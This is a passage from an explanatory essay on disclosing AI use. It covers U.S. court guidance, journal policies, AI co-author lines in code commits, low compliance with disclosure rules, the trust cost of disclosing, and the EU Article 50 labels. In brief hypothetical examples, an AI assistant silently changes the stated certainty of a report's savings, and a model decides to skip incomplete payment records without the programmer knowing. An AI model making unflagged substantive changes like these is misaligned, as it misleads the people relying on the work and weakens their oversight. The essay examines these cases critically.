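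Federal courts as a whole have left disclosure largely to individual judgment. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts circulated interim guidance on 31 July 2025, a month after Neals's faulty order, according to its letter to Grassley (2025). The Office warned judges and staff not to delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It also recommended that they independently verify all AI output and consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

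A judge could follow this guidance without telling the parties about any AI use. According to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, the guidance is not public, and the courts' AI task force may produce more guidance within a year. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, as Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) explains. In a survey of federal judges, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), one in three permitted AI use in their chambers and one in four had no official policy.

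State courts are also writing rules. New York's court system issued its first AI policy, which covers both judges and other staff, in October 2025, according to Ballard's *A Code of Artificial Conduct*.

Judges have been more willing to regulate lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) describes a growing number of orders on whether and how lawyers may use generative AI in court filings. Many of them don't distinguish generative AI from AI in general. A lawyer who must disclose any use of "AI" might have to report using an ordinary search tool, and a judge who receives such a notice with every filing will learn little from it.

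### Journals and software projects

Journals usually want authors to disclose AI use to both the journal and its readers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to tell the journal about AI use when they submit a paper and to describe it in the paper itself. It doesn't allow authors to list a chatbot as a co-author, because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for the work.

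Software can record AI use automatically. Programmers save their work in "commits", which are sets of changes with a short message attached. Claude Code adds a line to the message naming Claude as a co-author, unless the user turns this off. These lines are especially useful because the European Commission treats source code as outside Article 50's marking duty, and code leaves little room for the Anthropic watermark because its exact wording usually matters.

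In 2026, the guidance for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, asked contributors to name the AI tool and model version in an "Assisted-by" line. AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The record of AI assistance is therefore separate from the sign-off that makes a person answerable.

An automatic line doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but it applies to the whole commit. The same line would appear whether Claude had corrected a comment or decided that a program should skip incomplete payment records. The line also doesn't show whether the programmer knew about that decision.

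### Compliance and the cost in trust

Few researchers seem to disclose their use of AI in papers, even though most journals ask them to. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) found that 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy, and that most of these policies required disclosure. The study also examined the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, and only 76 disclosed any AI use. Many of the other authors may have had nothing to disclose, but signs of AI writing increased about as much in journals with a policy as in those without one.

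Some people stay silent because they don't realise there is anything to report. The analyst could truthfully disclose that she used an assistant to tidy up her draft and still leave out a change she never noticed. People who know they had help may also fail to mention it, as most of the Greenfields analysts did when they explained their choices.

People and organisations that use AI have a reason not to disclose it, because doing so can make others trust them less. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found that those who disclosed using AI for work such as analysis, communication and art consistently earned less trust than those who did not. This penalty remained when the disclosure was reworded or made compulsory. However, trust fell further when someone else exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves.

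This suggests a simple calculation for a writer who cares only about trust. Let *d* be the trust she loses by disclosing, *x* the trust she loses if someone exposes her, and *q* the probability of exposure. Staying silent costs her *q*·*x* on average, so it is the better choice whenever

*q* < *d*/*x*

If exposure would harm her twice as much as disclosure, she gains by staying silent unless her chance of being caught is more than even. Those figures are invented, and many people disclose because they think it is right, but the calculation shows why a duty to disclose may achieve little if nobody can check compliance. A watermark detector open to everyone would raise *q*, at least for text that a model had written or heavily edited.

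Writers may also benefit from not disclosing their use of AI. In Röttger and colleagues' first study, readers who didn't know the source found AI-assisted paragraphs much more informative than the writers' own. Publishers have a similar incentive. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated.

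Under Article 50, a publisher can legitimately avoid this penalty by reviewing its text properly, which is a good incentive if it leads to careful review. But the code of practice doesn't require a record of each review, so a publisher can also drop the label after a quick glance with little risk of discovery.

### What readers learn from a label

Sceptics object that a label shows that AI was used but not what it decided. The code of practice has one icon for AI-generated text and another for AI-modified text. If the city labelled the analyst's report "AI modified", a councillor would see the same icon whether the assistant had changed one verb or rewritten the whole recommendation. As AI assistance becomes routine, labels could also appear on so many documents that readers stop noticing them.

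The label in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is meant to inform people about the role of AI, not about whether the content is trustworthy. The Code encourages signatories to add a second layer that describes what the AI system modified, but does not require it. A layer that read "AI changed the stated certainty of the savings" would tell the councillor what to ask about. But someone at the city would first have to notice the change, and that person could then simply decide whether to keep it.

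Defenders of labels can reply that even a coarse record makes a later inquiry possible. If programmers discover that one model tends to skip incomplete payment records, they can first check the commits that name it. Without the co-author lines, they would have to search the entire program. A councillor who sees "AI modified" can ask the analyst for her original draft, which he would otherwise have no particular reason to request.

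This reply is convincing only if the earlier version still exists. Grassley complained that both faulty court orders had disappeared from the public docket without explanation, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* records his request that the judges restore the originals. Article 50 doesn't solve this problem, because the European Commission does not require providers to keep a full history of how content changed. The city could easily do so by keeping the analyst's first draft alongside the published report, so that anyone who questioned the word "will" could check what she had written.
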